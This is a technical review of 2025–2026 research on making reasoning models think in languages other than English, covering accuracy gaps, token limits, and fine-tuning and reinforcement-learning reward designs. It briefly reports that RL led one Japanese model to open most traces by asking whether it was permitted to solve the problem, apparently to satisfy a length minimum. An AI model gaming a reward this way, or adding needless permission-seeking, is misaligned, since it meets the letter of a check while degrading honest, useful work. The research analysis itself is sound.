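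Some of the early answers were probably memorized from the test. When the group changed one number in problems that the 32-billion-parameter model had solved without a reasoning trace, the model still gave the old answer for 32% of the English problems and 37% of the Swahili ones, although about a tenth of the edits had not changed the correct answer. A low score also doesn't always mean that the model depends on its written reasoning. Nemotron-32B, a model trained by reinforcement learning, scored only 0.11 on English MGSM because it tended to write the answer in the first fifth of the trace and then keep checking it.

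A readable trace for a school problem may therefore partly record an answer the model could have given without the written steps. The model needs those steps on AIME, so their quality in Thai or Swahili matters much more there.

### Misreading and reasoning apart

Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, tested whether the model misreads non-English questions. They let Qwen3-4B reason in English, as it normally does, on problems from three levels of PolyMath, and began some of its reasoning traces with a correct English translation of the question.

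| Question language | Easiest level | With translation | Hardest level tested | With translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.5% | 95.2% | 53.9% | 54.9% |
| German | 88.0% | 89.6% | 51.2% | 51.2% |
| Thai | 85.1% | 92.0% | 45.3% | 50.9% |
| Telugu | 69.9% | 87.7% | 40.8% | 50.1% |
| Swahili | 29.3% | 88.0% | 28.8% | 50.4% |

The translation closed 58.7 points of the 67.2-point gap between Swahili and English on the easiest problems, and 21.6 of 25.1 points on the hardest. Misreading therefore explained most of the Swahili gap at both levels. The German gap was much smaller, and misreading explained little of it. Taking the answer from the trace instead of the final reply changed the scores by a point or two, so when writing in Swahili, the model rarely reached the right answer in the trace and then gave a wrong one in the reply.

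*Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) describes reasoning traces that contain doubts about a question's wording while the final reply sounds confident. In one case, the trace described a Swahili problem as confusing, and the model then left out a bad orange that the problem mentioned. A reader who knows only Swahili sees the reply but misses the warning. To use these signals, Kang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the model's internal activity to flag misread questions. Translating only the flagged fifth of the questions raised average accuracy on the easiest level from 81.1% to 88.0%, close to the 89.4% from translating them all.

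All the traces in their experiment were in English, so it can't show how well a model reasons in Swahili. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (Barua, Eisape and colleagues, 2025) varied the language of the trace as well. The next table gives results for the 70-billion-parameter distilled model on AIME, where it scored 56.3% with both question and trace in English.

| Question language | English trace | Trace in the question's language | Match rate of those traces |
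|---|---|---|---|
| French | 58.7% | 41.7% | 87.7% |
| Chinese | 58.0% | 39.7% | 94.0% |
| Japanese | 55.0% | 6.0% | 25.3% |
| Thai | 51.0% | 21.3% | 81.3% |
| Telugu | 45.3% | 17.3% | 100% |
| Swahili | 55.3% | 25.3% | 99.3% |

This model's score fell one point when the question changed from English to Swahili, and another 30 points when the reasoning trace also changed to Swahili. Barua and colleagues marked an answer wrong if less than 90% of its trace was in the requested language. That rule explains much of the large drop in Japanese, where most traces slipped into Chinese, but not the losses in Swahili and Telugu, where nearly every trace met the threshold.

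The problem persisted in larger models. On AIME, the 32-billion-parameter distilled model reasoning in any of the nine other languages did no better than the 7-billion-parameter version working entirely in English. On MMLU-ProX, a multiple-choice test that needs much shorter traces, native reasoning was competitive in most of the better-resourced languages, and at 32 billion parameters it beat English reasoning for French and Chinese. The group attributes the contrast to the length of the reasoning. That is the most likely explanation, but the two tests also differ in subject, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

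The kinds of error also changed. In a sample of wrong AIME answers, failures to produce a proper answer, such as endless repetition, made up 0.7% of errors with English traces and 11.3% with native-language traces. In Telugu, missing or misapplied concepts rose from 14% to 28% of errors.

### The token limit

*The Token Tax* (2025) reports lower accuracy in languages that need more tokens per word, but those languages also tend to have less training text, so the correlation doesn't show how much the token limit matters. Goyal and Ray (2026) varied the limit itself in *Mind the Cap*, comparing native reasoning at a limit of *B* tokens with native reasoning at *rB* tokens. Here *r* is the number of tokens a language needs for each English token in parallel text. For Thai in Qwen3-8B, *r* is 2.55.

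With a limit of 256 tokens, the model solved 6.2% of the Thai MGSM problems. With 652 tokens it solved about 45%, a gain of 38.9 points. Raising the limit by the same proportion from 1,024 tokens added only 0.15 points. By then accuracy had levelled off at 79.0% in German, 47.1% in Thai and 33.7% in Swahili. Most studies of MGSM allow several thousand tokens, so the token limit is unlikely to explain much of the loss of accuracy on school problems in these three languages.

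On AIME competition problems, however, the 32-billion-parameter model's Telugu traces averaged 31,100 tokens under a limit of 32,768 in the tests by Barua and colleagues. At most about a tenth of them can have finished within half that limit. A higher limit might let some traces finish with a correct answer, but it would not help any that were repeating themselves, and the group didn't test one. The limit can't explain the lower accuracy in French, where the model's French traces averaged 7,700 tokens, fewer than the 11,000 it used when reasoning in English about the same questions.

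### What English reasoning loses

Reasoning in English has its own weakness, because the model first has to translate the question. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (Saji, Dabre and colleagues, 2025) gives a Hindi example. Mike has 5 pen pals and drops 2 of them. The others each send him two 5-page letters a week, and he does the same in return, taking 6 minutes a page. Reasoning in Hindi, QwQ-32B worked out 3 × 2 × 5 × 6 = 180 minutes, or 3 hours. Reasoning in English, it took the sentence to mean that Mike sends 2 letters in total, and answered 2 hours.

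GPT-4o-mini was used to judge how many of the model's wrong answers with English reasoning involved a mistranslated or missing detail. On MGSM, the share ranged from 77% in languages with little training text to 30% in widely used ones. On graduate-level GPQA questions, it ranged from 44% to 33%. Native speakers checked 150 cases and agreed with its judgments 77% of the time.

These are shares of the wrong answers, and English reasoning still produced fewer wrong answers overall. Its advantage was larger on GPQA than on MGSM. The judge looked only for translation mistakes and did not check whether reasoning in the original language would have avoided them. If English reasoning failed on 20 of 100 Swahili problems and 77% of those failures involved mistranslation, perfect translation could correct at most about 15 of them. Reasoning in Swahili might correct some of those 15 but would probably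 introduce new errors.

### Which causes have support

| Problems and languages | Best-supported cause of lost accuracy |
|---|---|
| School maths, widely used languages | Little loss to explain in larger models |
| School maths, Swahili and Telugu | Misreading the question, then poor traces and poor use of them |
| Competition maths, French and Chinese | Weaker reasoning over long traces |
| Competition maths, Swahili and Telugu | Weaker reasoning over long traces, with misreading added in some models |

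The effect of misreading varies widely between models. It explained most of the Swahili gap for Qwen3-4B. The 70-billion-parameter model understood Swahili competition problems almost as well as English ones, but its accuracy fell when it had to reason in Swahili. The gap may have narrowed since. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) found only limited differences between 43 question languages in two later models, though it did not control which language the models reasoned in.

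The evidence that models make poorer use of a finished reasoning trace outside English comes only from school maths. Translating Swahili or Telugu traces for AIME problems into English would show how much of the 28- to 30-point loss comes from the content of the traces and how much from the model's ability to use them in those languages.

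## August 2025 to July 2026: fine-tuning on translated reasoning, then reinforcement learning

In May 2025, fine-tuning on 100 to 250 translated reasoning traces could make a model reason in a chosen language, but the model lost much of its accuracy. Over the next year, developers used far more examples. They usually set the reasoning language with supervised fine-tuning, then used reinforcement learning to recover accuracy.

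### A reasoning language in the system prompt

In August 2025, a short recipe on OpenAI's developer site, *Fine-tuning with gpt-oss and Hugging Face Transformers*, combined prompting with training. Beeching, Gallouédec and Tunstall (2025) trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a line in the system prompt such as "reasoning language: German", so the user can still choose a language for each request.

The training set, Hugging Face's *Multilingual-Thinking*, contains 1,000 conversations. Another language model translated their reasoning traces from English into Spanish, French, Italian or German. The reply can be in a different language from the trace, as in one example with French reasoning and an English reply.

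Beeching and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each of the model's weight matrices *W* unchanged and learns a small correction to it:

*W*′ = *W* + (*α*/*r*) *BA*

where *A* has *r* rows, *B* has *r* columns and *α* sets the strength of the correction. With *r* = 8, as in this recipe, a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 weights needs 64,000 trained numbers instead of 16 million. Training took about 18 minutes on one H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia.

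In the main example, the user asks in Spanish for the capital of Australia and requests German reasoning. The model reasons in German and answers in Spanish that the capital is Canberra. The reasoning also places Canberra in the south-west of the Australian Capital Territory, although the city is in the north. The Spanish answer doesn't repeat this mistake, but a German speaker could notice it in the reasoning.

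Beeching and colleagues also asked the model to reason in Chinese and Hindi, which were not in the training set, and reported that it did. They did not measure how often the reasoning matched the requested language or how accurate the answers were, so the recipe shows that the method takes few resources but not how reliable it is.

### Where the training traces come from

Few people write out long reasoning in Thai or Turkish, so developers have to generate training examples by machine. They can translate English reasoning traces, or ask a strong model to reason in the target language and keep the responses with correct answers. Barua and colleagues compared these methods and found that translated traces gave better results.

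A likely reason is that even strong models reason less reliably outside English, so many of the traces they generate are unusable. When one group asked the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 for 37,500 solutions in five languages, only about 20,000 were both correct and in the right language. Translation avoids this loss but can introduce errors and unnatural phrasing.

The model's earlier training also limits what fine-tuning can achieve. Barua and colleagues fine-tuned several base models on the same 20,000 English traces, then tested them on MATH500. They included Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B with additional training on English and Chinese maths, and Qwen3-8B, which had much broader language coverage.

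| Base model | French question, English trace | French trace | Chinese trace | Telugu trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.6% | 67.2% | 76.2% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 90.6% | 21.2% | 39.8% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.4% | 89.2% | 70.6% | 30.0% |

The additional maths training slightly improved English reasoning about French questions but cut accuracy with French traces by 46 points. Accuracy with Chinese traces fell by 36 points, even though part of the additional material was in Chinese. Some of the fall may reflect a loss of language control, since Barua and colleagues counted traces in the wrong language as failures.

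### M-Thinker

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, tried to improve language control and accuracy together in models called M-Thinker. They started from the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Distilled-R1 models and trained them on maths problems in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai:

1. The model trained on the 20,000 or so usable solutions from DeepSeek-R1.
2. It attempted further problems eight times each, and the group kept those it solved at least once but not every time, taking 3,000 per language.
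3. It trained on these problems with GRPO.

The group then repeated the selection and the reinforcement learning once. The reward was

*R* = −1 if the format or language is wrong, and otherwise *c* × (1 + *s*)

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *s* is an alignment score between 0 and 1. To calculate *s*, DeepSeek-V3 compares the trace with one of the model's own correct English traces for the same problem and judges how far their intermediate results agree. For the tennis-ball problem, a Japanese trace that finds 6 new balls and then 11 in all would score close to 1.

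Suppose the model gives four answers to a Japanese question. The first two are correct and have Japanese traces, with alignment scores of 0.8 and 0.2. The third is wrong and has a Japanese trace, and the fourth is correct but has an English trace. Their rewards are 1.8, 1.2, 0 and −1, which give advantages of about +1.20, +0.65, −0.46 and −1.39. Training therefore discourages the correct answer with an English trace more strongly than the wrong answer with a Japanese trace.

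Zhang and colleagues also tested a softer reward of 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for the right language. The same four answers would then earn 1.0, 1.0, 0.1 and 0.9, and the English one would have a positive advantage. If *a* is the model's accuracy in the question's language and *b* its accuracy in English, English earns more on average when

0.9*b* > 0.9*a* + 0.1, or *b* − *a* > 0.11

A model that is more than 11 points better in English therefore has an incentive to abandon the question's language.

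The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results on MMATH, averaged over the five training languages. MMATH is a set of 374 maths problems of mixed difficulty. A response counts as matching only if both its trace and its answer are in the language of the question.

| Method | Match rate | Accuracy in any language | Correct and matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.3% | 58.6% | 6.9% |
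| Language instruction | 20.5% | 54.0% | 14.4% |
| Fine-tuning only | 14.1% | 54.9% | 10.7% |
| Reward for accuracy only | 0.0% | 65.9% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy and soft language reward | 76.0% | 56.6% | 43.1% |
| M-Thinker, first round | 99.2% | 57.2% | 57.0% |
| M-Thinker, second round | 99.4% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

The soft reward worked in four of the languages but left the match rate in Korean at zero. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model it failed in all five, while M-Thinker's strict reward produced a match rate above 99%. The group used langdetect for both the reward and the test, so any mixed-language traces that it wrongly accepted in training would also have counted as matches in the results.

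A model rewarded only for accuracy ended up reasoning in English, but it scored higher than M-Thinker did after a first round of training on the same problems. M-Thinker scored about 9 points lower at 7 billion parameters and 14 points lower at 1.5 billion. Zhang and colleagues write that their method almost overcomes the trade-off between language and accuracy, because the final model scored higher than the original one. The accuracy-only model is a better baseline, because the original model had no reinforcement learning.

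The difference for the larger model was 2 points in Portuguese and 5 in French, but 11 to 13 in Thai, Japanese and Korean. A second round recovered about half of the average loss, but the accuracy-only model didn't get a second round, which might have improved it too.

The group tested the method on the 1.5-billion-parameter model with parts removed to see what each contributed. Without the alignment score, the share of correct and matching responses fell from 35.4% to 31.7%. Using a 7-billion-parameter judge instead of DeepSeek-V3 also gave 31.7%, so the score was useful only with a strong judge. Skipping the initial fine-tuning lowered the share by just 2 points, which suggests that a strict enough language reward can largely set the language without it.

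*R3S* (2026) also uses the model's own English reasoning, but as a hint during training. If every attempt at a Thai problem fails, all the rewards are equal and GRPO gets no training signal from the group. A hint from an English solution can help some attempts succeed, and GRPO can then reinforce those attempts.

### ReasonXL

In April 2026, *ReasonXL* (Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues, 2026) applied the two-stage method with much more translated reasoning. Its corpus covers English, German, French, Italian and Spanish. The released version (described in *ReasonXL SFT*, Gurgurov and Röhr, 2026) has 2,538,450 examples in each language, each with a counterpart in the other four.

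The English originals come from ten existing collections of maths, science, code and general questions. Qwen3-32B translated each example's question, trace and answer separately, leaving formulas and code unchanged. Automatic checks then removed examples with untranslated passages, endless repetition or a final answer that differed from the English one. Translation took about 15,550 GPU hours, roughly three times as many as all the training that followed.

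Gurgurov and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model for each of the four languages other than English. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained the copies on 20,000 translated maths problems with a version of GRPO that omits the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the reward, a correct answer had a weight of 1.0 and the right language had a weight of 0.2, up from 0.1 in the April version. Smaller terms rewarded correct formatting and penalised repetition.

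An October 2026 revision reports results for two models, SmolLM3-3B and OpenThinker3-7B. Scores are averages over six tests in the target language, covering maths, science, reading and general knowledge. In every case, the match rate rose from 0% before training to 100% after reinforcement learning.

| Model and language | Original score | After SFT | After reinforcement learning | Match rate after SFT |
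|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, German | 63.5 | 55.8 | 63.7 | 96.5% |
| SmolLM3, Italian | 64.9 | 64.6 | 70.2 | 96.2% |
| SmolLM3, Spanish | 66.0 | 62.5 | 63.0 | 78.3% |
| SmolLM3, French | 64.5 | 60.9 | 61.8 | 95.8% |
| OpenThinker3, German | 59.9 | 42.6 | 60.7 | 87.3% |
| OpenThinker3, Italian | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.7 | 92.0% |
| OpenThinker3, Spanish | 69.9 | 51.7 | 57.6 | 72.5% |
| OpenThinker3, French | 67.9 | 45.4 | 58.7 | 80.9% |

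Supervised fine-tuning lowered every score, by 17 to 23 points for OpenThinker3. Reinforcement learning then raised all of them, but only the German and Italian models finished above their starting points. The Spanish and French models finished below theirs, by 3 points for SmolLM3 and 9 to 12 points for OpenThinker3.

### Whether ReasonXL matches English reasoning

The April version concluded that a model's reasoning language could be changed without reducing performance. At that point the group had tested only SmolLM3, and all four adapted models scored at least as well as the original. In the revised results, four of the eight adapted models score at least as well as the models they were adapted from.

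The averages also don't show large changes in individual test scores. The scores below are for OpenThinker3 before training and after reinforcement learning. MT-Math100 is a translated selection from MATH500, and Include tests regional knowledge.

| Language | MT-Math100 | GPQA | MGSM | Include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 69.7% → 63.0% | 44.3% → 28.6% | 70.0% → 81.4% | 37.8% → 51.7% |
| Italian | 67.5% → 61.4% | 42.2% → 29.1% | 74.2% → 84.0% | 57.8% → 66.1% |
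| Spanish | 67.9% → 49.5% | 49.7% → 31.3% | 89.9% → 64.4% | 59.3% → 57.9% |
| French | 69.9% → 52.5% | 47.9% → 31.6% | 84.0% → 71.8% | 52.3% → 54.0% |

In all four languages, accuracy on GPQA fell to within 7 points of the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on MT-Math100 fell too. The German average still rose because of large gains on MGSM and Include, where the original model had done unusually badly. That model had solved 70% of the MGSM problems in German but 90% of the same problems in Spanish.

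Some of the gain may come from better formatting. The original model may often have failed to present its German answers in the expected form, and reinforcement learning rewarded boxed answers, which the scoring program looks for first.

The test conditions also differed. The group gave the final models a system prompt in the target language that told them to think before answering, but tested the original and fine-tuned models without one. The prompt may have contributed to the higher scores and to the rise in the match rate after reinforcement learning.

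The most important comparison missing from ReasonXL is with a model given the same training in English. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded their 7-billion-parameter model only for accuracy, it gained 7 points while reasoning in English. A similar gain would be larger than every improvement in the ReasonXL results, including SmolLM3's 5.3 points in Italian. The models and tests differ, so this is only a rough guide. Dobler and colleagues later made the direct comparison by rewarding the same models for reasoning in either English or the native language.

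The ReasonXL results therefore support the narrower claim that two-stage training can make small models reason consistently in four European languages, and can sometimes restore the average score they had before training. The results don't establish that reasoning in those languages is as accurate as equally well-trained reasoning in English.

### What changes inside the model

The April version also examined how training had changed SmolLM3's weights. For French, most of the change came from supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning changed the weights about a tenth as much, so it seems to have only refined the fine-tuned model's behaviour.

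To find where the model sets its language, Gurgurov and colleagues used activation patching, copying activity from the French-trained model into the original one. They patched a single layer at a time, and only at the first step of the trace. When they patched layer 6, 7 or 8, about 80% of the output was in French. Patching other layers had almost no effect. This fits the results from prefilled openings, where controlling the start of a trace was usually enough to control the rest.

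In the April results, training a model for one language made it less accurate in some others. All four adapted models lost 1.0 to 3.9 points in English on MGSM and a reading test, and the French model also lost 3.1 points in German. A provider with users in many languages would have to run a separate model for each language or find a way to combine the models.

In September, Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) took the combined approach in *Building Multilingual Bridges*. They trained Tiny Aya L2-Thinker on a mix of multilingual reasoning, English reasoning and multilingual text without reasoning, so that it would reason in more than 60 languages. They report that it does this without losing performance.

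### TÜDÜM and the limits of a maths reward

In *TÜDÜM*, Bingöl and Türkoğlu (2026) applied the two stages to a larger and stronger model, Qwen3.5-27B, to make it reason in Turkish. They used LoRA to fine-tune it on 15,991 examples. About 60% were maths problems with Turkish solutions written by DeepSeek-V3.2, and most of the rest were science questions.

The reinforcement learning used only maths. To find problems of suitable difficulty, a smaller Qwen model tried each one twelve times, and Bingöl and Türkoğlu discarded those it always or never solved. That left 2,339. The reward had four parts:

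*R* = 1.0 × accuracy + 0.25 × format + 0.5 × Turkish + 0.2 × length

where the length term penalises very long responses. The results were as follows:

| Test | Original | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 82.2% | 78.9% | 86.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 74.4% | 67.8% | 72.2% |
| Turkish general knowledge | 82.3% | 79.5% | 79.4% |
| GPQA | 73.1% | 71.6% | 67.8% |
| Coding | 89.4% | 84.1% | 87.8% |
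| Following instructions | 88.6% | 72.9% | 74.9% |
| Average | 81.7% | 75.8% | 78.1% |

Bingöl and Türkoğlu report that the original model tended to switch to English on difficult problems and that fine-tuning mostly stopped this. They give no match rate for any stage, so readers cannot tell how much the model's use of Turkish increased in exchange for the lost accuracy, or whether reinforcement learning changed the language further.

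Reinforcement learning recovered 2.3 of the 5.9 points that fine-tuning had taken off the average score. The recovery was largest in competition maths, but the AIME 2024 score is probably inflated, because Bingöl and Türkoğlu chose the version saved after 50 training steps for having the best average on these same tests. Later versions scored between 75.6% and 82.2% on AIME 2024, no higher than the original model.

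Rewarding the model for maths did little for its other abilities. Fine-tuning cut the instruction-following score by 15.7 points, and reinforcement learning restored only 2 of them. The GPQA score had fallen further at step 50 but recovered to 72.3% by step 150. Bingöl and Türkoğlu recommend adding instructions, code and science questions with checkable answers to the reinforcement learning.

Some of the loss may come from shorter reasoning rather than the switch to Turkish. After fine-tuning, the average response to an AIME 2024 problem fell from 7,163 words to 4,202, probably because the model copied its teacher's shorter traces. The share of attempts that used up the thinking allowance fell from 15.6% to 2.2%. If all of those attempts failed, the original model was right in about 97% of the attempts it finished, and the fine-tuned model in about 81%. Comparison with a version fine-tuned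 on equally short English traces would show how much of the loss was due to Turkish.

### A Japanese model and its habits

*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) describes a similar project at the Japanese company CyberAgent. Jinnai started from Swallow, a version of Qwen3-8B further trained on Japanese text, and briefly fine-tuned it on maths and coding reasoning traces translated into Japanese.

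The first round of reinforcement learning gave separate rewards for format, Japanese reasoning and a correct answer, so a partly successful response still received some reward. Without the initial fine-tuning, all the rewards were equal in an average of 58% of the training batches, which gave GRPO no training signal. With fine-tuning, this share stayed below 7%. The second round required both a correct answer and precise formatting.

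The resulting model, CAT-Thinking, used Japanese in every trace, even for English questions. The test counted a trace as Japanese if it contained at least one character of hiragana, a Japanese script, so an English trace quoting a single word in hiragana would have passed, but the published examples are in Japanese throughout.

The same fine-tuning and first round of reinforcement learning failed on the ordinary Qwen3-8B. After 15,000 steps, only 6 of 192 traces contained any Japanese. Jinnai concludes that further training on Japanese text is necessary. That may be true of this recipe, but M-Thinker, which had a much stronger penalty for the wrong language, reached a match rate above 98% in Japanese with Qwen-based models that had no such training.

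CAT-Thinking performed about as well as the English-reasoning models on most English tests and worse on Japanese versions of GPQA and PolyMath. The comparison probably favours it, because all the models were limited to 4,096 tokens and only CAT-Thinking had learned to stay within that limit. On one biology question, its trace was 1,646 characters long, compared with 11,963 for Qwen3-8B. Jinnai concludes that English reasoning remains stronger.

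Reasoning in Japanese did not improve the model's judgement on Japanese cultural questions either. On a test of everyday moral judgements in Japan, CAT-Thinking scored 86.7% and Swallow 88.3%. CAT-Thinking also did worse on American, Canadian and British moral questions translated into Japanese, so Jinnai attributes the lower scores to training that consisted mostly of maths, code and logic.

Reinforcement learning also led the model to begin about 85% of its traces by asking whether it was permitted to solve the problem. Jinnai suspects this was an easy way to reach the ten-token minimum that the reward required. The Spanish version of ReasonXL needed a similar correction in April, when Gurgurov and colleagues added a penalty for unnatural punctuation, such as question marks around statements.

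A language detector would accept all of these sentences, as well as factual errors. For example, CAT-Thinking's trace for the biology question includes the suggestion that DSG, a chemical that links proteins together, might cut the links between them. The model still chose the correct answer.

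## April to August 2026: rewarding English or native reasoning across many models

In August 2026, Dobler and colleagues gave the same models the same training, except that they rewarded either English or native reasoning. ReasonXL lacked this comparison. English reasoning scored higher on average, but usually by only a few points.

The nine models have 1 to 8 billion parameters. Three are Qwen3 reasoning models, three are the pretrained Qwen3-Base versions, and the others are SmolLM3-3B and two Gemma 3 models from Google. The training problems came from the Multilingual Reasoning Gym, a program that generates puzzles with checkable answers, such as small Sudokus, logic problems and polynomial equations, in 14 languages. Dobler and colleagues trained on 62 types of puzzle and tested on those, on 30 other types, and on MGSM and PolyMath. The questions in each run were in one of the eleven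 MGSM languages or a mixture of all eleven. Each run lasted 500 steps, with 64 questions per step and eight sampled answers per question.

A puzzle type became harder whenever the model got more than 70% of its recent attempts right. A model that improved faster in English therefore moved on to harder questions sooner, so the training questions were not exactly the same under the two rewards.

### A bonus for correct answers only

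With the bonus for format included, the full reward in these runs is

*R* = *c* × (1 + 0.5*f* + 0.5*l*)

where *c*, *f* and *l* are each 1 if the answer, format and language are right, and 0 otherwise. This is a gated reward, because the language bonus depends on a correct answer.

*Beyond English-Centric Training* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a smaller GRPO study, gave half of its reward for a correct answer and half for a trace in the language of the question. The language half was ungated, meaning that a wrong answer could still earn it, as with DeepSeek's reward for R1.

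Suppose a model samples eight answers to a Swahili question, and four are correct. The table gives the rewards and advantages under both schemes. Dobler and colleagues only subtract the group's average reward to get the advantages. For the ungated column, the result is also divided by the standard deviation, as in the usual GRPO formula.

| Sampled answer | Gated reward | Advantage | Ungated reward | Advantage |
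|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, right format, Swahili trace | 2.0 | +1.25 | 1.0 | +1.41 |
| Correct, right format, English trace | 1.5 | +0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Correct, wrong format, Swahili trace | 1.5 | +0.75 | 1.0 | +1.41 |
| Correct, wrong format, English trace | 1.0 | +0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong, Swahili trace (two answers) | 0 | −0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong, English trace (two answers) | 0 | −0.75 | 0 | −1.41 |

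The gated reward makes every correct answer more likely and every wrong one less likely, and it reinforces correct answers more strongly when their traces are in Swahili. Under the ungated reward, a correct answer with an English trace scores the same as a wrong answer with a Swahili trace, so training favours neither.

Over many questions, the gated reward favours Swahili only if the model is accurate enough in it. Let *a* be its accuracy when it reasons in Swahili and *b* its accuracy in English. If the format is always right, Swahili reasoning earns 2*a* on average and English reasoning earns 1.5*b*, so Swahili earns more when

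*a* > 0.75*b*

The 14-billion-parameter s1 model was close to this limit on Swahili school problems, scoring 44.4% when reasoning in Swahili and 59.6% in English. Under the ungated reward, Swahili reasoning receives 0.5*a* + 0.5 and English reasoning 0.5*b*, so Swahili never receives less, even if the model gets every problem wrong when reasoning in it. An ungated reward of this size therefore controls the language more firmly but protects accuracy less. Dobler and colleagues report that their scheme avoided the collapses they had seen in preliminary runs on languages with little training text.

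### The gap between English and native reasoning

Both rewards usually got models to reason in the intended language. On questions in the training language, models trained with the native reward wrote 94.9% of their traces in that language, and models trained with the English reward wrote 90.7% of theirs in English.

English reasoning outscored native-language reasoning by an average of 2.8 percentage points on questions in the training language, with leads of 1.3 to 4.1 points depending on the model. The lead was much larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French, Chinese, Japanese or German. These averages combine puzzles with maths of every level, and the gap can be wider on hard problems. The table shows how many points Qwen3-4B-Base gained from training on questions in its training language. "Hard maths" means the upper three levels of PolyMath.

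| Language | All new tasks, native reward | All new tasks, English reward | Hard maths, native reward | Hard maths, English reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | +30.9 | +33.0 | +12.3 | +15.5 |
| Bengali | +31.8 | +33.6 | +9.9 | +16.5 |
| Telugu | +24.7 | +28.4 | +6.1 | +14.6 |

For Telugu, the gap was 3.7 points over all new tasks but 8.5 on hard maths. That is a large loss for a model that solved only 17.5% of the hard problems on average even with the English reward. A Telugu speaker who wants to check the reasoning would give up much more accuracy on a hard maths problem than on the new tasks overall.

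The smallest Gemma model had double-digit gaps even on easy maths. After training on Spanish questions, it gained 25.5 points on Spanish problems with the English reward and 14.7 with the native-language reward. After training on Thai questions, it gained an average of 17.2 points across all question languages with the English reward and 2.4 with the native-language reward.

A provider with users in many countries would probably prefer one model trained on a mixture of languages to eleven models trained on one language each. When trained on the mixture, the five models in the main comparison scored 2.4 to 3.2 points lower on new tasks with the native reward than with the English reward. Models trained on the mixture did slightly worse on the training puzzles than models trained only on the language being tested.

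Dobler and colleagues ran each configuration once, with the same settings throughout, so a small gap for a single model and language could be due to chance. The finding that English did better on average is more reliable, because English led in all five models.

### The models that the comparison leaves out

GRPO can strengthen only behaviour that already appears in the samples. If 2.5% of a model's traces are in Swahili, a group of eight has an 18% chance of containing at least one, so about 12 of the 64 groups in each training step would include a Swahili trace. At 0.1%, only one group every two steps would include one, and that trace might lead to a wrong answer and receive no reward. Dobler and colleagues therefore used the native reward only where at least 2.5% of the original model's traces were already in the target language.

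All three Qwen3-Base models and both Gemma models met this condition in every language, and the averages above come from these five. The condition excluded most languages for the four others. SmolLM3 and Qwen3-1.7B qualified only in Chinese, and Qwen3-8B in Chinese, German and Russian. These four models have already learned to write long reasoning traces, usually in English, so they most resemble the models that did not follow language instructions in the 2025 tests. The small average gap applies to models learning to reason in a language they already sometimes use, and does not measure how much accuracy an established reasoning model would lose if it were moved from English to Thai.

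The few results for such models are less encouraging. The table shows the change in accuracy on new tasks, averaged over the eleven question languages.

| Model and training language | Native reward | English reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Chinese | −3.9 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | −10.0 | −10.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, German | −5.6 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, Russian | −7.1 | −4.4 |

All eight versions scored lower after training. For Qwen3-8B in Chinese, the version rewarded for native reasoning did slightly better than the one rewarded for English, but both lost about 10 points, so the training itself did more harm than the choice of reasoning language. For models that rarely use the target language, ReasonXL's initial fine-tuning or M-Thinker's heavy penalty for the wrong language may work better.

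The main comparison also leaves out eight of the 50 pairs of runs because the English reward failed to produce English traces. Six of these involved the smallest Gemma model. On Chinese questions, it originally wrote 78% of its traces in English, but after training with the English reward it wrote 80% in Chinese. Including the eight pairs lowers the average gap from 2.8 to 2.4 points. The 2.8-point gap is the better estimate of the effect of language, because in the eight excluded pairs both versions reasoned in the same language.

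### Languages absent from training

A model trained with the native reward on one language often keeps reasoning in that language when a question is in another. On such questions, these models wrote 51% of their traces in the language they had trained on, 35% in the language of the question and 9% in English. A model trained only on Telugu might therefore reason in Telugu about an Italian question, which would be less useful to most Italian readers than reasoning in English.

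Training on the mixture largely solved this problem. The resulting models consistently reasoned in the language of the question, even when it was Italian, Korean or Portuguese, which were not in the mixture. They had apparently learned a general rule to match the user's language.

After training on a single language, English reasoning led by an average of 4.0 points on questions in other languages and 2.8 points on questions in the training language. Part of the difference may come from models reasoning in a language they had not practised. That can't explain the lead in the training language or in models trained on the mixture.

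Puzzle-solving skill carried over between languages more easily than the habit of reasoning in the question's language. With the English reward, training on Spanish questions raised accuracy on French versions of the training puzzles by 24.6 points, nearly as much as the 25.6 points from training on French. Swahili benefited less from training on other languages. Training on Swahili raised Swahili accuracy by 32.2 points, compared with 20.5 from training on Telugu, the next best language.

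### Losses on other tasks and languages

Some models improved in their training language but became much worse in other languages. After training on Swahili with the English reward, Qwen3-4B gained 6.6 points on tasks with Swahili instructions and English content, such as counting letters or sorting words. It lost 19.2 points on the same kinds of task when the instructions were in English and 14.8 when they were in Chinese. Among the Qwen3 reasoning models, only training on Swahili or Telugu had this effect.

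Accuracy on hard maths fell more widely. When Qwen3-4B was tested in the language it was trained on, its accuracy on hard problems fell from about 38% to 22%, averaged over the training languages, while its score on easy maths rose by one point. The losses were smaller when the training questions were in English. Over all question languages, this model lost 4.2 points on hard maths after training on English alone, but 22.4 after training on the mixture, in which only one question in eleven was in English. Dobler and colleagues trained without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, and suggest that adding it might reduce these losses but could also limit the gains.

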